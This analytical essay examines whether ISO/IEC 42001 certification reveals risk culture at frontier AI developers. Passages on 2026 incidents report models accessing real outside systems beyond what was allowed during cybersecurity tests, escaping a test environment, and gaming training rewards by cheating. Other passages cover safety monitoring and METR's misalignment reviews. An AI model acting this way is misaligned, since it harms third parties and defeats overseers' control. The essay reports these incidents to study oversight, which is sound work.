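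Advance notice of audits does not explain every failure. Short and colleagues describe a factory in Pakistan that auditors certified in 2012 to SA8000, a standard for working conditions. Weeks later, a fire there killed hundreds of workers, some of them trapped by locked emergency exits and barred windows. A factory that knows when auditors are coming can unlock its exits for the day, but the auditors could still have seen the bars on the windows.

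### Ready-made documents and rushed audits

Software can now produce most of the documents an auditor asks for. Much of this is legitimate, since a small company gains nothing by inventing its own layout for a risk register. But a template becomes dangerous when it contains the facts as well as the headings.

The best-documented recent allegations are about information security and involve Delve, an American start-up. Delve promised to use AI to prepare companies within days for ISO 27001 certification and for SOC 2, an American report in which accountants assess a company's security controls. In January 2026, one of its founders claimed it had over 1,000 customers in more than 50 countries, according to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*.

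*Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026), written by an anonymous employee of one customer, accuses the company of supplying fabricated evidence. It describes a platform that offered customers ten standard risks, three invented security incidents and minutes of board meetings that had never taken place, each of which they could accept with a click. It also reports that a public web page listed that customer as having strong security before its staff had done any of the work.

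DeepDelver admits that the employer knew its new policies were inaccurate and adopted them anyway, because nobody had time to rewrite them. This is how staff experience symbolic adoption. The employer wanted the certificate so that it could sell to larger customers, a supplier offered an easy way to get it, and the price fell from $15,000 to $6,000 during negotiations, with ISO 27001 included.

The more serious allegation concerns the auditors. DeepDelver analysed a leaked spreadsheet that linked to hundreds of draft SOC 2 reports, and claims that the drafts already contained the auditor's tests and conclusions when customers received them. Several details support the claim that software generated the reports:

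- Someone had typed the letter "g" into the fields for a company's name and website, and a draft report existed for a company called "g".
- Drafts from before early August 2025 lacked the word "The" at the start of one sentence, and later drafts all had it.
- One draft had one audit firm's name on the cover and another firm's licence number inside.

The evidence is detailed, but it comes from an anonymous critic and is much stronger on how the drafts were produced than on what the auditors did afterwards. Delve has denied wrongdoing. The consultancy blog Development Corporate reports that Delve describes itself as an automation platform that provides templates to auditors, and that Accorp, one of the audit firms, denied any affiliation with Delve. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) reports that Delve also said customers choose their own auditors. Even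 if that is true, it is a weak safeguard, because a customer who wants a quick certificate has little reason to choose a strict auditor.

A similar platform could easily offer an ISO/IEC 42001 package. It might include minutes in which top management "reviewed AI performance trends and approved two improvements", and the minutes would contain everything clause 9.3 requires. Tarnbrook's auditor could ask each executive separately what the two improvements were and who had argued against them. People who attended a real meeting can usually add something that is not in the minutes.

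Comparing clients' risk lists is another good test, and only the certification body can do it at scale. If 40 companies in different industries list the same ten risks in the same order, the auditor should doubt that any of them did a risk assessment. A reader with a single audit report cannot see this pattern, but searching for a few distinctive sentences from a public policy may find copies.

Security managers seem to share the concern about speed. SC Media's *UK cybersecurity managers question speed-focused certification programs* (2026) reports that 87% of UK cybersecurity managers surveyed by IO, which sells compliance software, doubted the credibility of certification programmes that prioritise speed. About a fifth believed that a certification could become obsolete soon after the audit. The survey does not show how many certificates are unsound, because it measures opinion and IO competes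 with the faster services.

IANS points out that if the certifications are flawed, the companies that relied on them may bear the legal risk. A hospital that had accepted such a certificate would need to find out which audit firm signed it, whether that firm was accredited, and whether the controls existed. It should ask for evidence from the supplier's systems instead of another policy. An example would be a log showing that the release tool blocked an untested update.

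### Complaints, withdrawal and legal penalties

Certification bodies point to accreditation as the main protection against careless audits. An accreditation body reviews a certification body's files and sends assessors to watch its auditors at work (a witnessed audit). A witnessed audit is a good way to discover that an auditor does not understand machine learning, but it is less likely to reveal leniency because the auditor knows the assessor is watching.

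A Gujarat-style back-check avoids this problem because the auditor does not know which readings someone will repeat. An accreditation body could similarly visit a few certified companies after their audits and recheck the same records. It would have to do so soon, before the company had changed the system or the people had left.

Anyone can also complain to a certification body about a company it has certified. ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires certification bodies to have a public complaints process, to keep the complainant's identity confidential, and to assign the decision to people who were not involved in the matter. If the certification body does not respond properly, the complainant can go to the accreditation body.

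Tarnbrook's contractor could use this route if the head of product ignored an alarming test result. But the certification body must also refer the complaint to Tarnbrook at a suitable time, and the details might identify the contractor. The certification body can investigate whether Tarnbrook followed its own procedures, but it cannot order the company to withdraw a model.

Withdrawing a certificate is the strongest penalty a certification body can impose, and the body loses a client when it does so. Under international rules, a company with a suspended certificate may not transfer it to a competing certification body, but it can let the certificate lapse and apply elsewhere from the beginning.

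Published figures do not show how often certification bodies use this power. ISO's yearly survey counts the certificates valid on one date, so it shows only the net effect of new certificates, withdrawals and companies that stopped paying. If a country has 1,000 certificates two years in a row, nobody may have left, or 150 companies may have left and 150 others joined. Even a count of the companies that left would not separate those that failed an audit from those that closed or lost interest.

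A low rate of withdrawal would also be ambiguous, because it could mean that companies correct their faults during suspension, as the rules intend, or that auditors avoid recording major nonconformities. Readers could tell which only if certification bodies published the number of major nonconformities, suspensions and withdrawals for each standard, along with the reasons. Publishing these totals would not reveal any client's secrets.

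Prosecutors can impose penalties that certification bodies cannot. In 2025, the US Department of Justice settled with eight organisations over cybersecurity claims and recovered almost $40 million, according to the law firm WSGR. The department has also charged a former manager at a government contractor with misrepresenting its security. Foley & Lardner's *DOJ Charges Former Executive in Criminal Case Alleging Cybersecurity Compliance Fraud* explains the prosecutors' theory that false statements about required controls can be criminal if the government relied on them, even without a data breach.

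These cases concern security requirements in government work, and the manager has been charged but not convicted. The same reasoning could apply to an AI developer that told a government customer it had run tests it had skipped. It would be much harder to apply to a statement such as "our leadership is committed to safety", because a prosecutor would struggle to prove it false.

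## Could certification show a sound risk culture at a frontier developer?

Customers would find it as hard as prosecutors would to establish whether a developer's leaders are committed to safety. A certificate can help them only if the standard's requirements match what a sound risk culture involves. Testing this requires a description of such a culture from outside ISO/IEC 42001. Both a 1991 report on nuclear power and the EU's code for advanced AI models provide one.

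### A yardstick from nuclear safety and EU law

An advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) introduced the term "safety culture" in its 1986 report on the Chernobyl accident. The group's *Safety Culture* (1991) defined it as the characteristics and attitudes that give plant safety the attention it warrants "as an overriding priority".

Attitudes are hard to observe, so the group looked for their effects. For example, managers might discuss with staff why a reactor's restart was delayed. Pay should not encourage high output at the expense of safety, and large organisations should have an independent unit that checks safety work and reports to senior managers. The group warned that good practices are "not sufficient if applied mechanically". It also expected most organisations to say, "But this is what we do already".

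The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers to comply with the AI Act. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) says they may demonstrate compliance by other means, and gives 2 August 2026 as the start of enforcement. The Code's *Safety & Security Chapter* (European Commission) covers the most advanced models. Its lead drafters assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to meet these obligations, whereas ISO/IEC 42001 has to suit organisations of every size.

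Commitment 8 of the chapter contains three measures. Measure 8.1 divides responsibility for risk among four groups:

- A board committee or similar independent body oversees how the company manages risk.
- The executives who run research and products are responsible for the risks their work creates.
- At least one other executive, who runs neither research nor products, supports and monitors this work.
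- Someone such as the head of internal audit tells the board whether it is adequate.

Measure 8.2 requires the board and executives to oversee the allocation of staff, money, information and computing power to the people with these responsibilities. Measure 8.3 requires the company to promote a healthy risk culture and gives seven examples of what that looks like.

The Code also leaves companies some freedom. A company with all four arrangements is presumed to meet Measure 8.1, but it may choose other arrangements. The seven signs of a healthy culture are examples, joined by "and/or". The Code is therefore more useful here as a guide to what an assessor should look for than as a pass-or-fail test.

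### Eight signs and the nearest requirement

Three of the signs below (delaying a release, learning from errors and checking outside partners) come from the IAEA report. The other five come from the Code, and most have a counterpart in the IAEA report.

| Sign of a sound risk culture | Nearest text in ISO/IEC 42001 | Must every certified company do it? | What an audit would see |
|---|---|---|---|
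| Leaders delay a release on safety grounds | Clause 5.1 (leadership), control A.6.2.5 (deployment) | No. A company that adopts the control must meet its release requirements, but it writes them itself | A changed launch date, with the reason in the minutes |
| Staff challenge risk decisions without penalty | Control A.3.3 (reporting concerns) | No. The control requires a process, and protection from reprisals is only guidance | A procedure, and perhaps a log of reports |
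| A board committee oversees risk | Clause 9.3 (management review) | No. Top management must review the system, but the board need not | Minutes of executives' meetings |
| An executive who runs neither research nor products monitors risk | Clause 5.3 and control A.3.2 (roles) | In part. Someone must report on the system's performance, but may also run a product | A role table |
| Pay and promotion do not punish caution | None | No | Nothing, unless the company volunteers it |
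| Risk work gets enough people, money and computing power | Clauses 5.1 and 7.1 (resources) | Yes, but the company decides what is enough | Budgets, hiring records and test schedules |
| The company learns from its errors | Clause 10.2 (corrective action) | Yes, if the error broke a requirement | Records of causes and corrections |
| The company checks that outside partners work safely | Clause 8.1 (operational control), control A.10.3 (suppliers) | Yes, but the company decides how | Contracts and records of checks |

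ISO/IEC 42001 is strongest where good practice produces a document, such as a role table or a record of a correction. It is weakest when good practice requires a manager to make a concession, such as delaying a launch, losing an argument or sharing control of a product, which is also when commercial pressure is strongest.

Incentives are the widest gap in what certification shows about risk culture. Suppose Tarnbrook pays its engineers a bonus for every launch that happens on time. An engineer who delays a launch by reporting an alarming result a week beforehand then costs the whole team its bonus. The auditor has no clause under which to record this, even if every engineer mentions it.

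Clause 10.2 is also narrower than the IAEA's idea of learning from errors because, in the Bureau of Indian Standards edition, it applies only when a nonconformity occurs. If Tarnbrook followed its test plan exactly and still missed a dangerous capability, it may not have broken any requirement, in which case clause 10.2 would not oblige it to look for the cause. Clause 8.1 partly fills this gap by requiring the company to monitor whether its controls work and to "consider" corrective action if they do not.

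The IAEA group wanted staff to report their own mistakes, even those with no apparent consequences. It accepted that managers must discipline people for gross negligence or repeated failures, but said they should not do so in a way that encourages others to hide errors. An auditor reading correction records could not easily tell whether staff had hidden errors.

The comparison matters in practice because the Code lets companies rely on international standards "to the extent they cover the provisions" of the chapter. Work done for ISO/IEC 42001 could help a developer show that it has assigned roles and resources. It would provide little evidence for Measure 8.3, beyond showing that leaders communicate the company's rules to staff.

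OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes its approach as "informed by" standards including ISO 42001. It names the board that oversees risk for EU purposes and the people who may propose changes to the framework, but does not discuss risk culture, incentives or protection for staff who object. The document is a public summary, so OpenAI may have internal rules on all three.

Anthropic goes beyond what control A.3.3 requires. Its Transparency Hub lists an emergency alert system, a forum for general concerns and an anonymous channel for possible violations of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic also has a policy against retaliation. However, it describes only the channel for violations as anonymous, so an engineer who believes a release is unwise but cannot point to a broken commitment may have to raise the matter under their own name.

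### Security incidents at Anthropic

Several events in 2026 showed how frontier developers behave when something goes wrong. Whether an auditor would have looked at them depends first on the certificate's scope. Anthropic has not made clear whether its certificate covers work on new models, while OpenAI's description of its management system includes new models.

During cybersecurity tests, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems in four incidents. A partner company had built the test environments. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left the connection open. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), neither Anthropic nor the partner knew about the mistake until July.

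OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had escaped from a test environment. Anthropic began searching its records two days later and stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day. It had found three incidents by the next day and published them on 30 July.

In September, Anthropic reported a fourth incident, which its first search had missed, and revised its explanation of the first three. In July it had called those closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models' behaviour. It concluded in September that the models had tended to dismiss evidence that the systems were real, and that it should not have made such strong claims in July. Its testing of the models before release had not revealed a problem this serious.

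If the tests were in scope, the mistake bears most directly on clause 8.1, which requires a company to control relevant services from outside suppliers. The IAEA group similarly expected nuclear operators to make sure the organisations they depend on meet their responsibilities.

An ordinary audit would almost certainly have missed the incidents themselves. Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 test runs, and the three incidents involved six of them. An auditor who picked 200 runs at random would have had less than a 1% chance of including one of the six, and would have needed to pick about 15,400 for a 50% chance. Each of the six runs contained at least ten hours of a model's work.

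The missing safeguard would have been easier to find. Anthropic says one measure that could have prevented the incidents was checking every route to the internet before the tests began. An auditor could have asked who had confirmed that the environments were sealed, and requested the record. But the auditor would first have had to recognize that a test with invented targets could be dangerous. Anthropic acknowledges that such tests can look low-risk, and specialists at both companies overlooked the mistake.

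The incidents are mixed evidence about culture. Anthropic searched for its own failures, stopped work immediately and withdrew an explanation that had been more favourable to its models. The IAEA group would probably have recognised this as learning from errors. But Anthropic began the search only after a competitor disclosed failures, and it did not find the earliest incident, from January, until August. Most of the public account comes from Anthropic, though METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, has agreed to investigate, with access to employees who may share confidential information.

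### What Anthropic gave up, and what it missed

Anthropic had also delayed some of its own work before the incidents became public. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how, by spring, teams were creating training tasks faster than the company's systems could check them. In April, Anthropic froze changes to these tasks for about a month and flagged over 10% of the tasks for problems, such as letting a model earn rewards by cheating. It also moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and paused most new product features. Teams had to meet strict criteria before returning to their earlier work.

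An auditor would have good reason to count this as evidence of commitment under clause 5.1 and of resources under clause 7.1, if those teams were in scope. Anthropic gave up product work months before the July disclosures, which staffing records and product plans could confirm.

In the same account, human reviewers misjudged some automated warnings about training tasks as false alarms, so flawed tasks stayed in use for longer than they should have. An auditor could have detected this in an ordinary audit by asking a second specialist to review 30 dismissed warnings without seeing the first decision. The specialist would need to understand how models learn to cheat, and a typical audit team may not have anyone who does.

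Anthropic also admits that, while working to improve security, it overlooked model tests, especially those run by outside partners. So a company can make large sacrifices for safety and still miss the hazard that causes its next incident.

### A filter that did not run

Another failure at Anthropic is a better test of ordinary auditing. In August, Anthropic disclosed that filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon had not run on contractors' chats between May 2025 and April 2026 (The Next Web, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*).

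Anthropic announced its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in January 2025, so its first surveillance audit was due by about January 2026, roughly eight months into the gap. If the contractors' chats were in scope, clause 8.1 required Anthropic to implement the controls it had chosen and monitor whether they worked.

An auditor could have checked this without judging anyone's attitude, by asking for a list of every route by which people reach the models and a log showing that the filter ran on each. But surveillance audits are short and cover only a sample of controls. Nothing public shows whether Schellman, Anthropic's certification body, looked at these filters or whether they were in scope.

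Anthropic disclosed the gap in its *Risk Report* (2026), which it publishes every three to six months. The blog post *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) discusses several other mistakes disclosed in the company's report, including unmonitored AI agents with access to sensitive resources. A secretive company with the same failures would have looked better, because outsiders would not have known about them. Counting disclosed failures is therefore a poor way to compare developers' cultures.

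### What METR's reviewers found

METR has reviewed parts of the August risk report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined the danger that models act against their developers' intentions. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to rate the risk of catastrophe as low. But they thought the risk was low mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect the risk if it were higher.

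ISO/IEC 42001 gives an auditor some basis for a similar criticism. Clause 6.1.2 requires a risk assessment process that can produce "consistent, valid and comparable results", and a method that might miss a higher risk is arguably not valid. But identifying the weakness required specialists in evaluating frontier models. An auditor with a year of AI experience would more likely see that the company had an assessment, criteria and a conclusion, and record that it had met the clause's requirements.

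METR's second review, published in November, covered the danger that AI could speed up AI research too quickly for developers to manage. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed an early warning threshold by mid-July.

A certification auditor could do little with this disagreement, because Anthropic would not have broken a requirement if it had followed its own procedure in deciding that its models were below the threshold. But the risk report has a section on an updated threshold for automated research, so the auditor could still ask who approved the update and whether they had seen the latest test results when they approved it.

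METR's independence had limits too. For the October review, Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. METR had far more access in November, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

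Even so, outsiders learned more about Anthropic's risks from these reviews than they could from its certificate. METR could publish its doubts and tell readers that Anthropic had removed evidence. A certification body must keep its findings confidential, so readers cannot tell whether the auditors granted a certificate easily or nearly refused it. However, METR's published conclusions concern the quality of Anthropic's reasoning about risk and do not show whether a junior engineer could safely have objected to it.

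### OpenAI's pause and shelved model

OpenAI's decisions are evidence about the first sign in the table, delaying work on safety grounds. In August, it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks. In this form of training, models earn rewards for good results. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons for the pause. One was the escape in July, when its models broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The other was early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability in OpenAI's own safety framework.

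The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI also put its largest training run on hold, and that the new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work being monitored.

OpenAI also adopted a rule that an auditor could check precisely. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the monitoring should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. Staff must then pause the run if they cannot confirm within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. An auditor could take 20 alerts and compare the time of each with the time of the decision and the record of the run. If training had continued for three hours after an unresolved alert, OpenAI would have broken its rule, and the auditor could record a nonconformity, provided OpenAI had made the rule part of a certified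 management system.

The records would not show why OpenAI's leaders paused training in August. They may have put safety first, but they may also have had little choice, since the break-in was already public and OpenAI had to repair its test environments anyway. An auditor would learn more from interviewing staff who had argued for or against the pause than from reading the minutes, especially if the auditor could find out what happened to those who lost the argument.

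OpenAI's decision in September is somewhat stronger evidence. Reuters reported on 28 September 2026 that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model fell short of the company's own standards in alignment tests. If OpenAI had adopted control A.6.2.5, an auditor should be able to find the release requirement, the failed test and the decision. But a model that deceives users or exceeds its instructions is also a poor product, so a company that cared only about sales might have made the same choice.

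A pause at one company is also weak evidence about another. The Next Web reports that Anthropic said it did not need to slow down. Anthropic may have been less cautious, or it may have already done similar work in April. Comparing the two companies would require knowing what risk each company's leaders thought they faced and what they were willing to give up to reduce it.

### The case for certification

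Little has been published on what ISO/IEC 42001 can show about frontier risk, and certified companies have made most of the case in its favour. When Anthropic announced its certificate, it listed "established roles, responsibilities and oversight" among the elements the auditors had validated. It hoped the certificate would further assure partners and the public. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this view, but the 2026 incidents lend it some support.

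Anthropic attributed the open internet connection to a misunderstanding with its partner. Control A.10.2 requires a company that adopts it to allocate responsibilities between itself, its partners and its suppliers. If one named person had been responsible for confirming that each test environment was sealed, the misunderstanding would have been less likely. A developer with an excellent culture can still make this mistake if everyone assumes a colleague has done the check.

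Outside auditors also return every year and can ask about things insiders have stopped noticing. They do not need to understand a model in depth to ask which safeguards run on contractors' chats. Even if the auditors overlook a fault, the company may find it while preparing its answer. Potoski and Prakash's results for air pollution suggest that regular audits can improve what companies do even when the standard sets no performance level, at least where regulators also monitor them.

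The most lasting benefit of certification may be the records it leaves. ISO/IEC 42001 requires a company to keep the results of its risk assessments and management reviews, to control changes to documents and to protect them from loss of integrity. After an accident, an investigator could use these records to establish what managers knew on the day they approved a release. Anthropic could search about 481 million records of its models' work in 2026 only because it had kept them. Leaders who expect someone to read their reasons later may also decide more carefully, though some will write less down.

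Certification also sets a minimum. A developer should not be able to get a certificate if it has never assigned responsibility for its management system, or if its executives have never reviewed that system. For a young company growing quickly, meeting that minimum could be a real improvement.

### The case against certification

The nuclear industry's main objection to relying on formal systems is that safety also depends on the people working under them. In his foreword to the IAEA's *INSAG 15* (2002), Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the agency, called formal management systems essential but considered it equally important to win the workforce's commitment to safety. ISO/IEC 42001 requires staff to know the AI policy, but they can know it without believing that their managers mean it.

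The lead drafters of the EU's safety chapter considered existing legal protections for whistleblowers too limited, and recommended that the EU's AI Office set up its own channel where whistleblowers can communicate anonymously. If they are right, a company's internal process for reporting concerns is not enough, even if it follows all the guidance in Annex B.

A more basic problem is that a certificate whose scope is commercial services may exclude the people who would first see dangers inside the company. Much of METR's work concerned such dangers, which could arise before any customer had access.

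Auditors might also not visit until months after a decision was made. Anthropic, for example, stopped its cybersecurity tests on the same day that it found signs of trouble. By the time a certification body visits, the outcome is known, the participants have had time to agree on an account, and those who objected may have left. The auditor can still read messages from the day if the company kept them and will show them.

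These weaknesses matter because a certificate is useful evidence of a sound risk culture only if developers with a poor culture are less likely to get one. Suppose that every frontier developer applies for certification and half of them have a sound risk culture. Auditors certify 95% of that half and 85% of the others, which have capable compliance teams and good documents. About 53% of the certified developers (95 out of 180) would then have a sound culture, barely more than the 50% among all applicants.

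If auditors refused half of the developers with a poor culture, the figure would rise to 66%. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, but the example illustrates why a stricter audit would make the certificate more informative even if the standard did not change.

In the first example, a refusal would be more informative than a certificate, since only 25% of the developers that failed would have a sound culture. But customers cannot use refusals as evidence, because certification bodies do not usually publish which applicants they turn down. A developer without a certificate may have failed an audit or never applied.

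## What an assessor would have to add

To tell a sound risk culture from good paperwork, an assessor needs evidence that a standard ISO/IEC 42001 audit does not collect. Bank supervisors and investigators of refineries and nuclear plants have collected such evidence for years. An assessor following their methods would widen the scope, survey all staff, interview some of them, trace past decisions, check pay and promotion, and then repeat the exercise.

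### Widen the scope to training and internal use

Tarnbrook's certificate covers 150 of its 3,000 employees. An assessor of risk culture would add the researchers who train and test the models, anyone who uses unreleased models inside the company, and the chief executive, who sets the launch schedule.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that auditors should examine the whole company, because an auditor can be right about one product and still mislead readers about its developer. For example, the public version of an assistant might be well controlled while engineers use an internal version with wider permissions. Or a company might protect its public service but leave the files that make up the model exposed. A thief who copied those files could run the model without any of the safeguards.

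The oil company BP went through a review of this breadth after an explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 people in March 2005. The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates such accidents, asked BP to commission an independent panel to review safety culture and corporate oversight at all five of its US refineries. James Baker, a former secretary of state, chaired the panel.

The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) examined process safety (preventing fires, explosions and leaks) at BP's five U.S. refineries. EHS Today's *Panel Finds BP Lacking in Safety Leadership* (2007) quotes the panel's conclusion that BP "has not provided effective process safety leadership" across the five sites. If the panel had examined only the Texas City refinery, BP could have blamed the local managers.

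### Survey all staff in confidence

The panel visited the refineries, read documents, interviewed people and surveyed the workforce about matters such as reporting, training and supervisors' support. It found an open and trusting environment at the Cherry Point refinery in Washington State, but not at Texas City, Toledo or Whiting. A company-wide average would have hidden this difference.

Izundu, an editor at the *Oil & Gas Journal*, quotes the panel's finding that BP "mistakenly interpreted improving personal injury rates" as evidence that process safety was acceptable. Falls and cuts had become rarer, but managers could learn little from this about the risk of an explosion.

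At Tarnbrook, an outside firm should run the survey and withhold individual answers from managers. It should report results only for groups of, say, ten or more, which means combining the two people who test for break-in skills with other testers. The firm should ask about events. Suppose 400 researchers reply, and 150 of them saw a test result that worried them in the past year. Of these, 90 told a manager and 40 heard what the manager decided. An auditor who read the company's log of concerns would learn nothing about the 60 who told no manager.

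The survey is less useful if few people reply, because those most afraid may be the least likely to answer. Managers may also press staff for favourable answers if the results will affect the company's reputation.

Companies may not use such a survey unless someone requires it. In *Impact of BP Baker Report*, Rodriguez, Payne and colleagues (2011) surveyed 384 subscribers to a process safety mailing list two years after the panel reported. They thought the findings applied to plants beyond BP, but said that few organisations had used the panel's publicly available survey.

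### Interview a random sample without managers

A survey can show how many people kept quiet, but interviews are better for finding out why. In nuclear power, the IAEA's method for assessing safety culture combines questionnaires with interviews, group discussions, observation and document review. Assessors can then look for contradictions. If most engineers write in the questionnaire that they challenge managers freely, but nobody does so in five meetings the assessors attend, the assessors should ask why.

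The Dutch central bank has reviewed behaviour and culture at banks and insurers since 2011. Its teams include organisational psychologists, who interview people and sit in on board meetings. They have described problems such as a dominant chief executive whom other directors rarely contradict. Findings about individual banks are confidential, so outsiders cannot easily check whether the banks that did badly in these reviews later got into trouble.

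At Tarnbrook, the assessor would draw names at random from the payroll, with extra names from the testing teams, and meet each person without a manager or compliance guide present. The sample should include people who left in the past year, since they no longer depend on the company for promotion. Tarnbrook would have to release them from any confidentiality agreement that stopped them speaking to the assessor.

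### Trace decisions from warning to outcome

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten a deep hole in the lid of the reactor vessel. Only a thin steel lining still held in the coolant. Investigators found years of warnings in the plant's records, including air filters that kept clogging with rust. The plant's owner analyzed the failure and concluded that management had focused on production and done the minimum to satisfy regulators.

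Staff had dealt with the clogged filters by changing them more often. An auditor checking whether they had changed the filters on time would have found nothing wrong. The failure became visible only when someone followed the rust to its source and asked who had known about it.

An assessor could do the same with six of Tarnbrook's release decisions. The assessor should choose them from a full list and include some launches that went ahead despite an objection, some that management delayed, and some with no recorded objection. For each, the assessor would find out who first saw a worrying result, whom they told, and what the final decision-maker read.

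Suppose a tester reports that a model completed 14 of 20 break-in tasks and might have completed two more with extra time. The company's limit is 15. A product manager shortens the report to "14 of 20, within the limit", and the head of product approves the launch. Everyone followed the procedure and nobody lied, but the head of product accepted the risk without knowing that the model might have exceeded the limit with more time. If the assessor finds the same kind of omission in four of the six cases, the company probably has a habit of softening bad news.

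The assessor should judge each decision by what people knew when they made it, because how a launch turns out depends partly on luck. The assessor should also find out what happened afterwards to anyone who objected.

### Check pay and promotion

No clause in ISO/IEC 42001 covers incentives, but bank supervisors have examined them closely. After the 2008 financial crisis, the US Federal Reserve compared how 25 large banks awarded bonuses and whether they adjusted those bonuses for the risks employees took. In 2011 it reported that the banks had made progress but had more to do.

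At Tarnbrook, the assessor could compare promotion rates for people who had formally objected to a release and colleagues at the same grade. The numbers would probably be too small to show whether objectors had been penalised. If 40% of their colleagues were promoted but only three of 12 objectors were, chance alone would produce a result at least that low about 23% of the time. The assessor would also have to read the objectors' performance reviews, where a phrase such as "slows the team down" might explain a low rating.

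Employees' incentives also depend on any shares they own. Brundage and colleagues point out that many experts in frontier AI own shares in the companies that develop it, though they raise this as an obstacle to finding independent auditors. An engineer whose savings are mostly in Tarnbrook's shares could lose far more from a delayed launch than from a missed bonus.

### Repeat the assessment

Before Davis-Besse restarted in 2004, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered its owner to have outsiders assess the plant's safety culture every year for five years. Repeating the assessment helps because a single result is hard to interpret. If 20% of Tarnbrook's researchers say they would hesitate to report a concern, nobody knows whether that is high for a developer. A rise to 35% a year later would mean the company has a problem, whatever is normal elsewhere.

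Brundage and colleagues suggest examining governance and safety culture once or twice a year, with extra reviews after major releases or serious incidents. They also want each audit conclusion to lapse when the facts it relied on change. A culture assessment of Tarnbrook should therefore lapse if, for instance, a new chief executive replaces the head of research and doubles the launch bonus.

### Do culture surveys predict accidents?

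The evidence for these surveys is weaker than their popularity suggests. In 2010, Beus, Payne and colleagues combined earlier studies of safety climate, meaning employees' perceptions of safety at their workplace. Past injuries predicted climate scores better than climate scores predicted later injuries, so a low score may partly reflect past accidents. Of the topics these surveys covered, employees' view of management's commitment to safety predicted injuries most reliably, which is some support for asking staff about their leaders.

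In a 2014 article, Morrow, Koves and Barnes compared survey answers from 63 US nuclear sites with the sites' safety performance. Sites with better survey scores tended to perform better over the same period, but the evidence of a link with later performance was tentative.

In March 2010, reviewers from Lloyd's Register surveyed the crew of the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig at the request of its owner, Transocean. They judged the rig relatively strong in many core aspects of safety management, but 46% of the crew surveyed thought that some colleagues feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations. On 20 April, a blowout on the rig killed 11 people.

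This shows how a favourable overall judgement can distract from a worrying answer, so an assessor should publish the answers to the main questions for each part of the company instead of combining them into one score. Fear of reprisals may not predict blowouts, since crews on rigs that never exploded may have given similar answers.

Severe accidents in frontier AI are too rare to test such forecasts, so a survey is better used as evidence of what employees experience now. If half of a company's testers say they would not report an alarming result, the board has good reason to act.

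### Can a standard require a good culture?

ISO has tried to put culture into the requirements of the new edition of ISO 9001, its most widely used management system standard. Quality culture and ethical behaviour now appear in the requirements on leadership, awareness and the work environment, according to the American National Standards Institute's *ISO 9001:2026*. In ISO/IEC 42001, culture appears only in notes and guidance.

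How much the change would require of executives depends on the word "promote". Quality Gurus' *ISO 9001:2026 Draft* quotes draft clause 5.1.1 as requiring top management to "promote quality culture and ethical behaviour". An executive can promote a culture without creating one. If Tarnbrook's head of product gave a speech on ethics each spring and ridiculed cautious engineers for the rest of the year, the speech would still be some evidence of promoting ethical behaviour. But the auditor would at least have a requirement against which to judge the engineers' accounts.

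People who train and audit companies differ on how much will change. Quality Gurus, a training provider, expects that leaders will have to show they are building quality and ethics into daily work. *The draft ISO 9001:2026 has been released*, by the certification body DNV, refers to new guidance on how leaders can demonstrate this. But in *Revision of ISO 9001 progressing to final stage*, DNV says it does not expect major difficulties for companies already certified. That would be surprising if auditors intended to test culture strictly, because some certified companies presumably have a poor culture.

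LRQA's *ISO 9001 publication date confirmed* says that the standard's expanded annex of guidance adds no obligations, and that companies will probably have until about September 2029 to switch to the new edition. It may therefore be years before anyone can count how often auditors record a nonconformity over culture.

A standard could require companies to measure their culture, so that auditors would not have to judge it themselves. For example, it could require a developer to have an outside firm survey all staff in confidence each year, give the full results to the board and record what management changed in response. An auditor could easily check whether the company had done these things. The standard should not set a pass mark, such as 80% of staff agreeing that they can raise concerns safely, because managers would then have a strong reason to influence the answers.

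The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission was similarly cautious in 2011, when it set out the traits of a good safety culture in a policy statement rather than a binding regulation.

### Five ways to organise the assessment

An assessor needs someone to appoint them, and a right to see the evidence. The table compares five possible arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who appoints the auditor | Access | What the public sees | Leadership and culture |
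|---|---|---|---|---|
| A frontier supplement to ISO/IEC 42001 (hypothetical) | The developer | Records and staff within the certificate's scope | The certificate, unless the supplement requires more | Whatever the supplement requires |
| The proposal by Brundage and colleagues | Usually the developer | Limited at the lowest level, nearly complete at the highest | A summary or redacted report | Interviews at lower levels, a full culture assessment at level 3 |
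| A review by METR | The developer and METR, by agreement | Internal reports, and sometimes further evidence or staff | METR's conclusions, subject to agreed redactions | Mostly the quality of reasoning about risk |
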